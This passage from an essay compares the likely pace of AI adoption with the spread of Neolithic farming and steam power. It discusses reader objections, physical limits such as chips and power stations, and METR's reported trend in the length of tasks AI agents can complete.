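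The factor of ten is weak evidence, though, because two transitions give only one ratio. It also depends on which process is timed. Farming took about 3,000 years to spread from Greece to Denmark, but about two centuries to replace foraging there. The same reader asked when to start timing the AI transition, since 2024 might have been its first year or its seventh. Archaeologists have the same difficulty with farming, because the start date can differ by thousands of years depending on whether they choose the first sowing or the first domesticated crop.

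Other readers questioned whether the steam engine is the right comparison, because capable AI could do much of the engineering needed to put itself to use. People had to do all the work of improving steam engines and redesigning factories. One reader suggested comparing AI with an educated immigrant, who can find useful work within months without anyone redesigning the economy.

Another reader used Hanson's distinction between complements and substitutes to argue that artists may take decades to learn to work well with AI, but their customers can replace them with it overnight. The reader had planned to pay artists thousands of dollars for decorative capital letters on a website, but dropped the plan the night image generators became good enough.

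This seems the strongest objection to Crawford, but it applies only where AI can do the whole job. A website owner can change suppliers in an evening because nothing else has to change. A hospital or a chip factory that replaces one task still has to wait for the other tasks. How much of the economy resembles the website is an open question, and we can't answer it from the farming record. Households that took up farming replaced some wild foods quickly and kept others for centuries.

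### Seeds, settlers and software

The timescales in the archaeological record come from processes that AI does not share. A cereal changes only from one harvest to the next, and barley took about two thousand harvests to domesticate. Developers can test a change to a program many times in a day and copy an improved version exactly to any suitable computer.

Farming spread largely at the pace of families having children and moving, which in Europe averaged about a kilometre a year. Software can be copied across a continent in seconds, but companies have to build the chips, data centres and power stations it runs on at the speed of ordinary industry. Robots and laboratories would have to be built at that speed too. These limits have more in common with Crawford's factories than with anything in the Neolithic.

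Forecasters also have direct measurements of AI, whereas no one took such measurements of farming as it spread. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the length of tasks the best AI agents could complete in about half of attempts had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the length more than triples every year.

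These were mainly software tasks, which are easier to score than most work, and finishing longer tasks is not the same as producing more output. But writing software is a large part of AI research, the activity most likely to speed up later progress. Researchers can also repeat the measurement with each new model, whereas they may never have a reliable figure for the world's population in 5000 BC.
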